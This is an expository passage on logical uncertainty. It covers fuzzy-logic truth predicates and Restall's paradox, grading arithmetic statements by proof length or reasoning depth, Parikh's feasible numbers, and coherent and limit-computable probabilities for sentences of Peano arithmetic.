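Warrigal's method has to exclude any sentence whose calculated value jumps. For example, "this sentence's truth value is less than 0.5" has no consistent value if it evaluates to 1 whenever its value is below 0.5 and to 0 otherwise. Replacing "less" with "significantly less" makes the change gradual, and Warrigal estimates that the sentence's value is then about 0.49.

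The same problem affects any predicate for being wholly true. Suppose D(A) had the value 1 when A has the value 1, and 0 otherwise. The sentence "D does not hold of this sentence" could then have no consistent value, because if its value were 1, it would have to be 0, and if its value were below 1, it would have to be 1. So a language that allows self-reference cannot contain D.

The connectives of Łukasiewicz logic cannot define D. Robert McNaughton proved in 1951 that they express exactly the continuous functions made up of straight pieces with integer coefficients. Logicians often add D to fuzzy logic as an extra operator, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, but adding it here would bring back the paradox.

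The connectives can approximate D as closely as we like. Let Aₙ be n copies of A joined by the strong "and". If A has the value 1, so does Aₙ. If A has the value 1 − δ, each copy reduces the total by δ, so Aₙ has the value max(0, 1 − nδ). With a hundred copies, Aₙ has the value 0 whenever A has a value of 0.99 or less. The corresponding Liar, "a hundred copies of this sentence, joined by the strong 'and', are not true", has a consistent value of 100/101.

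The logic thus cannot express everything we say about it. "The Liar has the value ½" should be wholly true if the Liar's value is ½ and wholly false otherwise, so its truth value jumps too. A commenter on Warrigal's post pointed out that the post describes the logic using exact values, which the logic itself cannot refer to. A predicate for a reasoner's own probabilities has a similar problem with exact values.

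### Restall's sentence

Once the language has quantifiers, it can define D using the claim that all of A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on are true. If A has the value 1, so does every Aₙ, and so does the claim. If A has any lower value, the values of Aₙ eventually reach 0, so the value of the claim, which is their infimum, is 0.

Arithmetic can compute the number that encodes Aₙ from n and the number that encodes A. The diagonal lemma therefore provides a sentence R that is equivalent to "not all of R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on are true", where Rₙ is n copies of R joined by the strong "and". Restall used an infinite sequence of this kind to show that the T-schema causes trouble even in Łukasiewicz logic. Abram Demski and Adrià Garriga-Alonso go through the argument in *Infinitesimally False*, an essay on LessWrong. The value of R has to be 1 minus the infimum of the values of the Rₙ, and there are two possibilities:

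- Suppose R has the value 1. Then every Rₙ has the value 1, and the infimum is 1. So R has the value 1 − 1 = 0, which contradicts the assumption.
- Suppose R has the value 1 − δ, where δ is greater than 0. Then Rₙ has the value max(0, 1 − nδ), which is 0 once n is at least 1/δ. The infimum is 0, so R has the value 1 − 0 = 1, which again contradicts the assumption.

Brouwer's theorem covers only finite sets. Warrigal cites a version that covers infinite ones, but it still requires each value to depend continuously on the others. When there are infinitely many values, this means that for any desired accuracy, finitely many of them must be enough to determine the result. The infimum doesn't meet this condition. Even if the first million values are all 1, a single 0 later in the list brings the infimum down to 0.

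Some infinite sets of sentences do have a solution. In Stephen Yablo's paradox, each sentence in an endless list is equivalent to the claim that all the later ones are untrue. A commenter on *Infinitesimally False* pointed out that giving every sentence the value ½ is a solution.

### What ω-inconsistency means

Restall's argument shows that there is no way to assign real values to all the sentences if the quantifiers range over the ordinary natural numbers. This does not mean that the axioms prove a contradiction. A theory is *ω-inconsistent* if, for some property, it proves that 0 has the property, that 1 has it, that 2 has it and so on for each number, but also proves that some number lacks it. (Logicians use ω for the sequence of natural numbers.)

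An ω-inconsistent theory may still be consistent, because a proof is finite and can use only finitely many of these results about individual numbers. Stern (2018), in *A Note on McGee's ω-Inconsistency Result*, explains that the *ω-rule* would produce an outright contradiction. This rule lets a reasoner conclude that every number has a property from infinitely many premises, one for each number.

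Bacon derives Restall's result from the rules of the logic instead of from truth values. R is equivalent to "some Rₙ is untrue", so we can prove that if R, then some Rₙ is untrue. Łukasiewicz logic lets us move the quantifier to the front, so there is some n such that if R, then Rₙ is untrue. This means that R and Rₙ joined together are untrue. Joining R and Rₙ gives Rₙ₊₁, so some sentence in the sequence is untrue. That is equivalent to R, so the theory proves R. It can then prove R₁, R₂ and every other sentence in the sequence one at a time, although R is equivalent to the claim that they are not all true.

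Hájek, Paris and Shepherdson (2000), in *The liar paradox and fuzzy logic*, asked whether one can extend PA with a many-valued truth predicate T that obeys the T-schema. Bacon credits them with showing that the combination is consistent. But they also proved that it becomes inconsistent if one adds two assumptions, which Smith summarizes. The first is that induction applies to properties that involve T. The second is a general law that T commutes with the connectives, so that, for instance, "A and B" is exactly as true as "A is true and B is true" for all sentences A and B.

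R shows why these assumptions are too strong. The theory proves R, which is the same as R₁, so R₁ is true. If Rₙ is true, then so is Rₙ₊₁, because Rₙ₊₁ is Rₙ joined with R. By induction, every Rₙ is true, which contradicts R. Smith notes that one could refuse to apply induction to T on the grounds that truth is not a genuine property, but he thinks Restall's result is bad enough on its own.

How much the ω-inconsistency matters depends on what the theory is for. Barrio and Da Re point out that the theory proves nothing false about numbers in the plain language of arithmetic, and that one could consistently add every arithmetical truth to it. For the digits of pi, then, ω-inconsistency does no harm. They object that the theory cannot be true of the standard model. Every model of the theory contains extra elements larger than every natural number, and the truth predicate applies to some of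 these elements even though they don't encode sentences. They conclude that this predicate doesn't express truth for arithmetic. The logician Shunsuke Yatabe regards the extra elements as secondary and as a natural result of the expressive power of truth. Barrio and Da Re reply that other theories, including Hartry Field's, let sentences refer to their own truth and still keep the standard model.

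### Field's theory

In *Saving Truth from Paradox*, Field called quantifier-free Łukasiewicz logic in some ways the most successful theory he had considered so far. He proved that one can add a truth predicate T to a suitable quantifier-free language so that T(A) always has the same value as A, while sentences without T keep their classical values. But such a language cannot express ordinary generalizations about all numbers, so Field built a different theory to include them.

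In outline, Field starts from the ordinary natural numbers and gives every "if" sentence a provisional value. He then uses Saul Kripke's method to work out which sentences containing T are true or false, given these values. He uses the results to revise the values of the "if" sentences, and repeats the process through an infinite series of stages. A sentence ends up with the value 1 if it settles at 1, 0 if it settles at 0, and ½ otherwise. Sentences of plain arithmetic have their classical values at every stage.

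This theory keeps the T-schema and the standard model, but its rules for "if" are more complicated. Bacon notes that its "if" is substantially weaker than Łukasiewicz's. In particular, the step in the proof of R that moved the quantifier to the front is not valid in Field's logic.

Smith also questions what the intermediate values mean. If the middle value originally stood for a sentence that had not yet become true or false, it marked the absence of a truth value, and he can't see what many degrees of absence would mean. This is a reasonable worry about the table of self-referential sentences. The strengthened Liar has the value ⅓ because that number solves an equation, and nothing about the sentence suggests that a third of it is true.

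### Values infinitely close to 1

*Infinitesimally False* proposes keeping Łukasiewicz's connectives and adding more truth values. If a version of R mentions only R₁ to R_N, for some ordinary number N, and has the value 1 − δ, then the least true sentence in the sequence is R_N, with the value 1 − Nδ. R's value must equal 1 minus the value of R_N, so 1 − δ = 1 − (1 − Nδ), which gives δ = 1/(N + 1). The value of R is therefore N/(N + 1), which gets closer to 1 as N increases. With an infinite sequence, the value would have to be less than 1 but greater than every real number below 1, and there is no such real number.

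The *hyperreal numbers* include one. They extend the real numbers with *infinitesimals*, positive numbers smaller than every positive real number. They also include *hyperfinite* numbers, which are larger than every ordinary natural number but obey the same basic laws of arithmetic. The infimum no longer works as a rule for "every", because it doesn't always exist. For example, the sequence 1, ½, ¼ and so on has no greatest lower bound, because if an infinitesimal ε is below every term, so is 2ε. Demski and Garriga-Alonso therefore let the quantifiers range over a hyperfinite number of cases, H, and use the minimum instead.

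The calculation is then the same as for N. If R has the value 1 − ε, the least true sentence in the sequence is the last, with the value 1 − Hε. The equation is 1 − ε = 1 − (1 − Hε), so ε = 1/(H + 1). R is therefore infinitesimally less than wholly true, and the last sentence, with the value 1/(H + 1), is infinitesimally more than wholly false.

This blocks Restall's proof but doesn't show that the new theory is consistent, and its authors doubt whether it is still Peano arithmetic (PA). If the quantifiers cover only H cases, the axioms for addition may apply to at most H numbers, whereas in PA every number has a successor. They also suspect that they may have found a hierarchy much like Tarski's, a series of theories that can each define truth for smaller theories but not for itself. They describe this concern as a rough indication of the problem, not a proof.

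Changing the quantifiers can also make matters worse. *IKT^ω and Łukasiewicz-models* (Fjellstad and Olsen, 2020) considers a rule that treats "some x has P" as an infinitely long strong "or", adding up the values of all the cases and capping the total at 1. Let L be equivalent to "there is no x such that L is true". Whether L is true doesn't depend on x, so every case has the same value as L. If that value is above 0, infinitely many copies add up to more than 1, so "some x" gets 1 and L gets 0. If the value is 0, the sum is 0 and L gets 1. A single sentence is now enough to rule out every assignment of values.

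Even with infinitesimals, the truth values must depend continuously on one another. The truth value of the claim that all the Rₙ are true now falls from 1 to 0 over an infinitesimal distance instead of jumping, so the claim still can't test for exactly 1. In the comments on *Infinitesimally False*, a reader proposed the sentence "this sentence has truth value 0", which would be paradoxical with either real or hyperreal values. The reply was that the language can express arbitrarily close approximations to a test for truth value 0, but not the test itself, and that this is "a real compromise".

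## Can statements be graded by how hard they are to prove?

Degrees of truth don't distinguish between the sentences of plain arithmetic, but the work needed to prove them varies enormously. Suppose the shortest PA proof of a sentence has n symbols, and let m be the length of a routine proof, say a million symbols. We could grade the sentence ½ + ½ × m/(m + n). If PA refutes the sentence, and the shortest refutation has n symbols, the grade is ½ − ½ × m/(m + n). Undecidable sentences get ½. A theorem whose shortest proof has a thousand symbols gets about 0.9995, and one that needs a million symbols gets 0.75.

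### The grade depends on the proof system

We could also count lines instead of symbols, but a line can contain a formula of any length. Buss's *Bounded Arithmetic, Proof Complexity and Two Papers of Parikh* explains a trick, due to the logician William Craig, that packs a whole proof into one line. Suppose we replace the axioms of PA with all sentences of the form "A and k = k", where k is a number that encodes a PA proof of A. A program can still recognise these axioms, because it can decode k and check the proof. The new system has the same theorems as PA, but each now follows from an axiom in a small, fixed number of lines, so every theorem gets nearly the same grade.

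Rohit Parikh excluded such systems in a 1973 paper by allowing only finitely many axiom patterns and rules. Under this restriction, line counts can be informative. He proved that, for one such version of PA, if each of A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on can be proved within the same fixed number of lines, then PA also proves that A(x) holds for every x.

How hard a theorem is to prove depends on the system, even among natural systems. Second-order arithmetic covers sets of numbers as well as numbers, third-order arithmetic adds sets of sets of numbers, and so on. Kurt Gödel stated in 1936, without proof, that each step up shortens some proofs by more than any computable function can bound. *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* (Buss, 1994) gave the first publicly known proof of this for length measured in lines. For some fixed k, there are infinitely many sentences about numbers that each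 have a proof of at most k lines in the higher system, but their shortest proofs in the lower system grow without limit. Both systems prove these sentences, so the difference in difficulty has nothing to do with whether they are true.

### Short sentences with enormous proofs

By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence G equivalent to "no PA proof of this sentence has fewer than a googol symbols". If G had such a proof, it would be false, and PA could disprove it by checking that proof, so PA would be inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, G is true. PA can also prove G by checking each of the finitely many shorter strings, but the proof has at least a googol symbols. On the scale above, G's grade therefore exceeds ½ by at most 5 × 10⁻⁹⁵, yet anyone who follows this argument should be about as confident of G as of PA's consistency.

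PA can even give a short proof of "PA proves G". If G had no proof at all, it would have no short proof, so it would be true, and a finite check would prove it. Parikh found sentences of this kind, and Buss notes that the gap between the two proof lengths can exceed any given primitive recursive function. (These are the functions that a program can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed in advance.)

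Consistency claims show the same mismatch. Let Con(n) be the sentence "PA has no proof of a contradiction with at most n symbols". Buss (2021) reviews results by Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*, showing that the length of the shortest proof of Con(n) grows almost in proportion to n. Someone who trusts PA has the same reason to believe Con(n) for every n, however long the proof is.

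### The cost of finding the grade

In 1956 Gödel wrote to John von Neumann about the time a machine needs to decide whether a formula has a proof of n symbols. He thought that if the time grew only in proportion to n or n², a machine could take over mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions, apart from choosing the axioms. Gödel claimed in the letter that the time can't grow more slowly than n, and Buss proved this in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs II* (1995). All known methods are far slower than this lower bound, and a method whose running time grew only as a power of n would imply P = NP.

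Finding a proof doesn't settle the grade either, because there may be a shorter one. Paolo Ruffini's argument that no general formula in radicals solves equations of the fifth degree took about 500 pages and still had a gap. Niels Henrik Abel later proved the result in under ten pages. A search for a proof or disproof of an undecidable sentence never ends, so it can't confirm that the grade is ½.

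### Inconsistent theories that are safe to use

Long proofs can also protect a reasoner. Parikh's *Existence and feasibility in arithmetic* (1971) begins with the number 67 raised to the power 257⁷²⁹, which nobody could write out in digits, and examines what it means to claim that such a numeral exists. Alexander Yessenin-Volpin had earlier suggested a collection of "feasible" numbers that contains the successor of each of its members but stays below a limit such as 10¹². This looks like the paradox of the heap, in which adding one grain never turns a non-heap into a heap.

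Parikh made the idea precise by adding a predicate F to PA, where F(x) means "x is feasible". Carbone (1999), in *Cycling in Proofs and Feasibility*, lists these axioms:

- F(0).
- If F(x), then F(S(x)).
- If F(x) and F(y), then F(x + y).
- If F(x) and F(y), then F(x · y).
- If x = y and F(x), then F(y).
- If F(x) and y < x, then F(y).
- Not F(θ), where θ is an expression for one particular, enormous number.

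The induction axioms don't apply to F, since they would immediately make every number feasible. But the theory is still inconsistent, because one can get from F(0) to F(θ) by applying the second axiom over and over.

Much shorter proofs are possible. The multiplication axiom gives the lemma "if x is feasible, so is x²". Applying the lemma twice gives the same result for x⁴, applying that result twice gives it for x¹⁶, and each further round squares the exponent. Carbone constructs a proof of at most 10n + 7 lines that 2^(2^(2ⁿ)) is feasible, so 107 lines are enough for 2^(2¹⁰²⁴). Robert Solovay's method uses nested quantifiers to reach a *tower* of about n twos, 2^(2^(2^…)), in a number of lines proportional to n. A tower of five twos has 19,729 digits.

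Parikh proved that the contradiction has no short proof if θ is large enough. Suppose a proof in the theory with F ends in a sentence B that doesn't contain F. If θ exceeds a bound calculated from the proof, then PA alone proves B. So if PA is consistent, the theory has no proof of 0 = 1 whose bound is less than θ.

Carbone states Parikh's bound using three features of the proof. Let k be the number of logical axioms of the form "if t has A, then some x has A" in which A contains F, and let r be the number of quantifiers in those formulas. Let n be the number of times the proof uses the special axioms for F. If T is a tower of ½k(k + 1) twos with r on top, then θ must be greater than a tower of n × T twos. For example, if k = 2, r = 1 and n = 10, then T is 2^(2^(2¹)) = 16, and θ must be greater than a tower of 160 twos. Solovay's method shows that no bound with a fixed number of exponentials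 would be enough.

Albert Dragalin found a bound that depends only on the number of lines, N. In this version θ must exceed a tower of H twos, where H is a tower of 39N fours with 39N on top. If θ exceeds this bound when N is a googol, every proof of a contradiction has more than a googol lines, so nobody will ever write one. Parikh's version of PA has a symbol for every primitive recursive function, so we can write such a θ as a short expression.

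A reasoner who can write only short proofs can use this theory safely, although a logically omniscient reasoner would have to reject it. The same idea helps with the bet on the googolth digit of pi, where a reasoner who supposed the wrong parity could derive "I will win a billion dollars". Any such derivation can be turned into a refutation of the supposition that is about as long, so if every refutation is too long to write, the derivation is too. But Parikh's theorem guarantees this only for F, and nobody has proved that the digit's parity lacks a short proof.

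In *On Feasible Numbers*, Sazonov (1995) objects that θ has to be absurdly large. Intuitively, 2¹⁰⁰⁰ is already infeasible, but that can't be added to Parikh's theory as an axiom, and neither can the much weaker claim that a tower of 1,000 twos is infeasible. Sazonov proposes restricting the logic by removing the *cut rule*, which allows a lemma to be proved and then used elsewhere in a proof. This blocks the shortcuts, but it also removes one of the main ways mathematicians keep proofs short.

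In *Feasible constructivism*, Gorbow and Linnebo (2026) count a construction as feasible if the number of steps is at most a polynomial in the length of the input, rather than below a fixed limit. They make this precise with a weak arithmetic devised by Buss. Computing a number's successor is then always feasible, so the paradox of the heap doesn't arise. This standard suits families of questions, such as "is the nth digit of pi odd?", better than single sentences. For any one digit, a program that simply prints the right answer takes a fixed number of steps, even if nobody knows which program that is.

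### Counting case splits

Marcello D'Agostino, Luciano Floridi and colleagues measure difficulty by how many nested suppositions an argument needs. Their *depth-bounded Boolean logics* deal with sentences built from "and", "or", "not" and "if", without quantifiers. *Depth-bounded Belief functions* (Baldi and Hosni, 2020) describes the system, in which a sentence has the value 1 if the reasoner holds the information that it is true, 0 if they hold the information that it is false, and \* otherwise.

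These values are not truth-functional. A website that rejects a login may report that either the username or the password is wrong. The user then has the information "A or B" but has neither A nor B. In other cases A, B and "A or B" are all unknown. So when A and B both have the value \*, "A or B" can be 1 or \*, whereas in Kleene's tables it is always unknown.

At depth 0, a reasoner can use only information it actually holds. It can infer q from p and "if p then q", or from "p or q" and "not p". At depth k, the reasoner may also choose a sentence β that occurs in the premises or the conclusion, and suppose first β and then "not β". If it reaches the same conclusion both times at depth k − 1, it may accept that conclusion. Baldi and Hosni call β *virtual information* because the reasoner doesn't actually hold it.

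There is a well-known proof that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational. Let q be this claim, and let p be "√2 to the power √2 is rational". The proof establishes two premises:

- If p, then q, because √2 is irrational and √2 to the power √2 is an example.
- If not p, then q, because raising the irrational number √2^√2 to the power √2 gives √2² = 2.

At depth 0, the reasoner can't get q, because deriving it from either premise requires p or "not p", and it has neither. This matches the tables, which allow both premises to have the value 1 while p and q have the value \*. At depth 1, the reasoner supposes p and gets q from the first premise, then supposes "not p" and gets q from the second. Since q follows either way, the reasoner can accept it without knowing whether p is true. The reasoner needs depth 1 even to prove "p or not p".

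For each fixed k, a computer can decide whether a conclusion follows at depth k in time that grows as a power of the length of the sentences, but the power increases with k. Every valid inference of classical propositional logic appears at some depth. If one fixed depth were enough for all of them, P would equal NP. Like proof length, depth depends on the system, because a rule that allowed other choices of β could make some inferences shallower.

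### Beliefs that improve with effort

Baldi and Hosni combine depth with degrees of belief, although depth by itself is not a degree of belief. They start from *belief functions*, which measure how strongly the evidence supports a statement. Support for a statement and support for its negation may add up to less than 1, so instead of a single probability the reasoner has a range, from the support for the statement to 1 minus the support for its negation.

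On one interpretation, a statement's support is the probability that the evidence proves it. Suppose a source is reliable with probability 0.8, and it reports "if p then q" and "if not p then q". If the source is unreliable, its report provides no information. At depth 0 the evidence proves neither q nor "not q", so the range for q is from 0 to 1. At depth 1 a reliable report proves q, so the range narrows to between 0.8 and 1. Baldi and Hosni show that greater depth generally gives tighter bounds, and that under suitable conditions the limit is an ordinary belief function or probability function.

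The 0.8 in this example came from the source's reliability, and reasoning only showed what it supported. For the googolth digit of pi, no feasible depth of reasoning from the axioms shows whether the digit is even or odd, so the range stays at 0 to 1 unless the reasoner adds an assumption, such as treating the digits as random.

*Levels of belief* are a related idea from artificial intelligence. In work by Hector Levesque, Gerhard Lakemeyer and others, a sentence belongs to level k if an agent can conclude it with effort of at most k. In *Resource-bounded inference with three-valued neighborhood semantics*, Klassen (2015) develops a logic of this kind. He explains that it specifies what an agent would believe after a given amount of effort, not how much effort the agent should make. He acknowledges that his measure of effort doesn't yet describe human performance well.

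### Programs that predict the remaining effort

Theorem-proving programs can use estimates of effort to choose which unfinished proof to work on. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, described in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (2025), writes proofs in Lean by choosing commands called tactics. In training, it receives a reward of −1 for each tactic, so the total reward from any position reflects how many steps remain in the proof. Its network learns to suggest tactics and to predict this total.

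In *LeanProgress*, George, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to predict directly how many steps remain in a proof. They collected about 80,000 proof trajectories and labelled each position with the number of steps left in the shortest proof their search had found. Most of the original proofs had only one or two steps, so they gave more weight to long ones. On 8,820 test positions, the model had an accuracy of 75.8% and an average error of 3.15 steps. Without the earlier steps of the proof as input, accuracy fell to 62.5% and the average error rose to 5.08 steps.

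George and colleagues then combined these predictions with an existing prover's ranking of tactics. On its own, the prover had solved 41.4% of the test theorems from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and they report an improvement of 3.8%. This is a modest but useful gain from a model small enough to run on a personal computer.

The training data came only from successful proofs, so the model learned to estimate how many steps remain when a proof exists. It will still predict a number of steps for a false statement.

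### What effort says about truth

If PA needs at least 10⁵⁰ symbols to prove or refute each of the earlier claims about the googolth digit of pi, their grades all lie within 5 × 10⁻⁴⁵ of ½, although the reasonable credences range from 0.1 to almost 1. The grade for "the digit is odd" is right only because the evidence happens to be balanced.

Failing to find something can be evidence that it doesn't exist. Klassen discusses the inference "if I had an older brother, I would know about it", and suggests reading "I would know about it" as "it would be obvious to me". Similarly, if Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes) failed for a small number, a computer would quickly find the counterexample. Computers have checked every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸ without finding one, which is some reason to believe the conjecture.

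A failed search for counterexamples is a stronger reason to believe a statement if counterexamples would be likely to appear in the range searched. A standard formula, the logarithmic integral, overestimates the number of primes up to x for every large x that anyone has checked directly. But J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that it is sometimes an underestimate, and the first known region where this happens is near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶. To learn from a failed search, a reasoner needs to estimate how likely the search was to find a counterexample if the statement was false, and that estimate is a credence.

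Credence and effort therefore have different uses when a reasoner decides what to try to prove. A reasoner with only an afternoon to work may do better to try a conjecture with a credence of 0.4 whose proof, if one exists, would probably take an hour than one with a credence of 0.9 whose proof would probably take a year.

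## Can ordinary probabilities be assigned to all of arithmetic?

Neither a degree of truth nor a measure of proof effort can serve as a credence that the googolth digit of pi is odd. Probability theory has rules for credences, and logicians have known since the 1960s how to apply them to sentences of a formal language instead of events such as coin tosses. These rules work well for a reasoner who has already deduced everything that follows from the axioms, but not for one who is still calculating.

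### The rules of coherence

Suppose P gives each sentence a number from 0 to 1. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, call P *coherent* with respect to a theory if it obeys two rules:

- If the theory proves A, then P(A) = 1.
- If the theory proves that A and B are not both true, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

Other familiar laws follow from these. "A or not A" is a theorem, and A and "not A" are never both true, so P(A) + P(not A) = 1. Suppose the theory proves "if A then B". Then A and "not B" are never both true, so P(A) + P(not B) is the probability of "A or not B", which is at most 1. Since P(not B) = 1 − P(B), P(A) ≤ P(B), so a statement is never more probable than its consequences.

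A small theory shows where such probabilities can come from. Its only axiom is "there are either two or three things", and its language can only say whether things are identical. A set of two coins is a model, and so is a set of three. Every other model agrees with one of these on all sentences. Suppose the two-coin model has weight 0.7 and the three-coin model has weight 0.3, and the probability of a sentence is the total weight of the models in which it is true. Then "there are exactly three things" gets 0.3, "there are at least two things" gets 1, and "there are exactly four things" gets 0. Both rules hold. A theorem gets probability 1 because it is true in both models, and if A and B are never true together, the probability of "A or B" is the sum of their probabilities because no model is counted twice.

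Every coherent assignment for this theory has the same form. Each sentence is true in both models, in neither, or in exactly one, so the theory proves it, refutes it, or proves it equivalent to "there are exactly two things" or "there are exactly three things". Once "there are exactly three things" has a probability, the two rules determine the probability of every other sentence.

Haim Gaifman proved in 1964 that the same is true of theories in general. In *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, Yuan (2016) states the theorem as follows: an assignment that gives a theory probability 1 is coherent if and only if there is a probability measure on the theory's models such that P(A) is the chance that A is true in a randomly chosen model. PA has too many models to list with a weight for each, so the measure gives weights to sets of models. These weights must add up correctly even over infinitely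 many sets, although the second rule mentions only two sentences at a time. They do so because of the *compactness theorem*: if infinitely many sentences have no model in common, then some finite number of them already have none.

Smith's formula for belief as expected truth does not specify which cases to sum over. For coherent credences, these cases are the models of the theory, by Gaifman's theorem.

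### Logical omniscience

Every theorem of Peano arithmetic (PA) is true in every model of PA. A coherent assignment that gives PA's axioms probability 1 therefore gives each theorem probability 1, however long its shortest proof is. PA settles every digit of pi, so the claims "the googolth digit of pi is odd" and "the googolth digit of pi is 7" each get probability 0 or 1.

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) make the same point about the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the digit is a 7, the axioms prove it, so they also prove "if 1 + 1 = 2, then the digit is a 7". Since a statement is never more probable than its consequences, a coherent reasoner must then be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2. Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of this problem to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

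Only undecidable sentences can have probabilities between 0 and 1. If P gives "PA is consistent" a probability of 0.9, the other 0.1 belongs to non-standard models containing an element that, within the model, encodes a proof of 0 = 1. The element is larger than every ordinary number, so it doesn't encode a real proof. Yuan describes this as uncertainty about which model of PA is the "true" natural numbers.

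A coherent reasoner can still learn about undecidable sentences. If it comes to accept that PA is consistent, it discards the models in which PA is inconsistent and rescales the weights of the rest. If PA's consistency had a probability of 0.9, and a stronger claim that implies it had 0.81, the stronger claim rises to 0.81/0.9 = 0.9. But as Yuan points out, mathematicians also change their minds just by thinking longer and proving something new. A coherent reasoner can't do this, because it was certain of every theorem from the start.

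The betting example shows why a bounded reasoner can't use these probabilities. A coherent reasoner would pay up to a dollar for the ticket on "the googolth digit is odd" if the digit is odd, and nothing if it is even. This is a good policy, but a reasoner must already know the digit to follow it.

### Why no program can calculate coherent probabilities

No program can calculate coherent probabilities for PA, even one too slow to be practical.

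Suppose a program could calculate P(A) for any sentence A with an error of at most ¼. Its result would be at least ¾ for every theorem and at most ¼ for every refutable sentence. We could then build a second program, the *separator*, that outputs "high" if the result is above ½ and "low" otherwise. The separator would always stop, and it would output "high" for every theorem and "low" for every refutable sentence. Because it could output either for an undecidable sentence, its task looks easier than deciding what PA can prove.

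The following program, C, shows that a separator is impossible. C first runs the separator on the sentence "C prints 0". A program can refer to its own code in this way by much the same method that lets a sentence refer to itself. C then does the opposite of what the answer suggests:

- If the separator answers "high", C prints 1. PA can prove this by describing the run step by step, so it refutes "C prints 0". The separator should have answered "low".
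- If the separator answers "low", C prints 0. PA can prove this too, so the separator should have answered "high".

Logicians express this by saying that the theorems and refutable sentences of PA are *recursively inseparable*. A lemma in *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, an essay on how to update beliefs about mathematics, depends on the same fact.

Allowing larger errors doesn't help much. With an error of at most 0.49, theorems would still get at least 0.51 and refutable sentences at most 0.49, so the program would yield a separator. One-sided bounds don't help either. If a program could produce lower bounds that rise towards P(A) for every sentence A, it could do the same for "not A". Subtracting those bounds from 1 would give upper bounds on P(A), so the program could approximate P(A) to any required accuracy by waiting until the upper and lower bounds were close enough.

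### Demski's random theories

A program can, however, produce successive estimates that eventually settle on a coherent probability, as long as it doesn't have to indicate when they have settled. Functions that a program can calculate in this way are called *limit-computable*.

Demski, in *Logical Prior Probability* (2012), constructs a limit-computable *prior*, a set of credences to hold before seeing any evidence. A random process generates sentences one symbol at a time, so that short sentences are more likely than long ones. It adds each sentence to a list unless the sentence would contradict those already on the list. The prior probability of a sentence A is the chance that A eventually appears on the list. Demski starts with an empty list, but starting with the axioms of PA would give PA probability 1.

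Suppose that, in the theory of two or three things, 2% of the sentences generated are equivalent to "there are exactly two things" and 3% to "there are exactly three things". The rest are either theorems, which change nothing, or refutable sentences, which the process discards. The first sentence generated from the other 5% determines the number of things, so "there are exactly three things" has a probability of 3/5.

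The resulting probabilities are coherent. Every theorem has probability 1, because with probability 1 it eventually comes up, and the process accepts it since a theorem never contradicts a consistent list. If A and B are incompatible, no list contains both. A list that contains "A or B" must eventually contain one of them, because it can't consistently rule out both. The chance of getting "A or B" is therefore the chance of getting A plus the chance of getting B.

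No program can run this process exactly, because no program can tell in every case whether a list is consistent. Demski approximates it by building many random lists and searching each one for contradictions within a time limit t. Whenever the search finds a contradiction, the program removes the latest sentence. It stops building a list when A or "not A" comes up, records which one, and increases t before starting the next list. Every contradiction has a finite proof, so undetected contradictions become rarer as t grows, and the proportion of lists with A approaches the prior probability of A.

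The estimates may be poor for a very long time. In notes from a later workshop, Jeremy Hahn restates the process with the probability of choosing a sentence proportional to 2 to the power of minus its length. If "not A" is one symbol longer than A, it is half as likely to be chosen, so A comes first two times out of three. Let A be "the googolth digit of pi is 7". While t is too small for the program to detect relevant contradictions, its estimate will be about ⅔, when a reasonable credence is 0.1. The estimate will eventually approach 0 or 1, but it may never pass through 0.1 on the way, and nothing in the method favours that value.

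Demski's prior also leaves some doubt about PA's consistency. PA can't refute the sentence "PA is inconsistent", so the process sometimes adds it to the list before anything rules it out.

### Hutter's prior and Gaifman's condition

*Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Ng and colleagues, 2012) describes a different prior, meant for reasoners who learn general laws from examples. Suppose someone gives "every swan is white" a probability of 0.2 and then observes numbered swans. If the first n are white, the new probability is 0.2 divided by the prior probability that those n swans are all white. If that divisor falls towards 0.2 as n grows, the new probability approaches 1. If the divisor levels off at 0.5, the new probability never exceeds 0.4, however many white swans the reasoner sees.

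The divisor levels off at 0.5 if there is a weight of 0.3 on models in which every numbered swan is white but some swan without a number isn't. *Gaifman's condition* rules out such a weight by requiring the probability of "every x has Q" to be the limit, as n grows, of the probability that all the numbers from 0 to n have Q. Hutter and colleagues prove that an assignment can learn every general law that is true in a suitable model exactly when it obeys Gaifman's condition and gives a positive probability to each sentence that is true in at least one suitable model. The suitable models are, roughly, those in which named objects are enough to reveal every difference the language can describe. For the natural numbers, the names are 0, S(0), S(S(0)) and so on.

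Their construction takes a list of all the sentences that have a suitable model. For each sentence, it picks a model in which the sentence is true. The model for the ith sentence gets a weight of 1/(i(i + 1)), so the first three weights are 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12. The weights add up to 1 because 1/(i(i + 1)) = 1/i − 1/(i + 1), so all but the first term cancel. Every sentence on the list has a positive probability because its own model has a positive weight.

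Gaifman's condition rules out uncertainty about pure arithmetic. For example, if Goldbach's conjecture about even numbers is true, PA can prove each case by a finite check, so every finite collection of cases has probability 1. Gaifman's condition sets the conjecture's probability to the limit of these probabilities, which is also 1. If the conjecture is false, PA can refute it with a counterexample, so its probability is 0. A reasoner who obeys the condition must therefore be certain whether the conjecture is true before checking any even numbers, even if PA can't decide it.

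### What limit-computable probabilities must get wrong

A *Π₁ sentence*, such as Goldbach's conjecture, says that every number passes a test that a program can carry out. A *Π₂ sentence* says that for every number there is another such that the pair passes such a test, as in "for every n there is a prime p greater than n such that p + 2 is also prime".

Ideally, a limit-computable prior would assign probability 1 to every true Π₁ sentence, since a true one passes every test that anyone can run. But Will Sawin and Abram Demski found in 2013 that if a computable series of coherent estimates converges to probability 1 for true Π₁ sentences, it must converge to arbitrarily low probabilities for some short, true Π₂ sentences. They did the work at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, whose *New report* (2014) gives the abstract.

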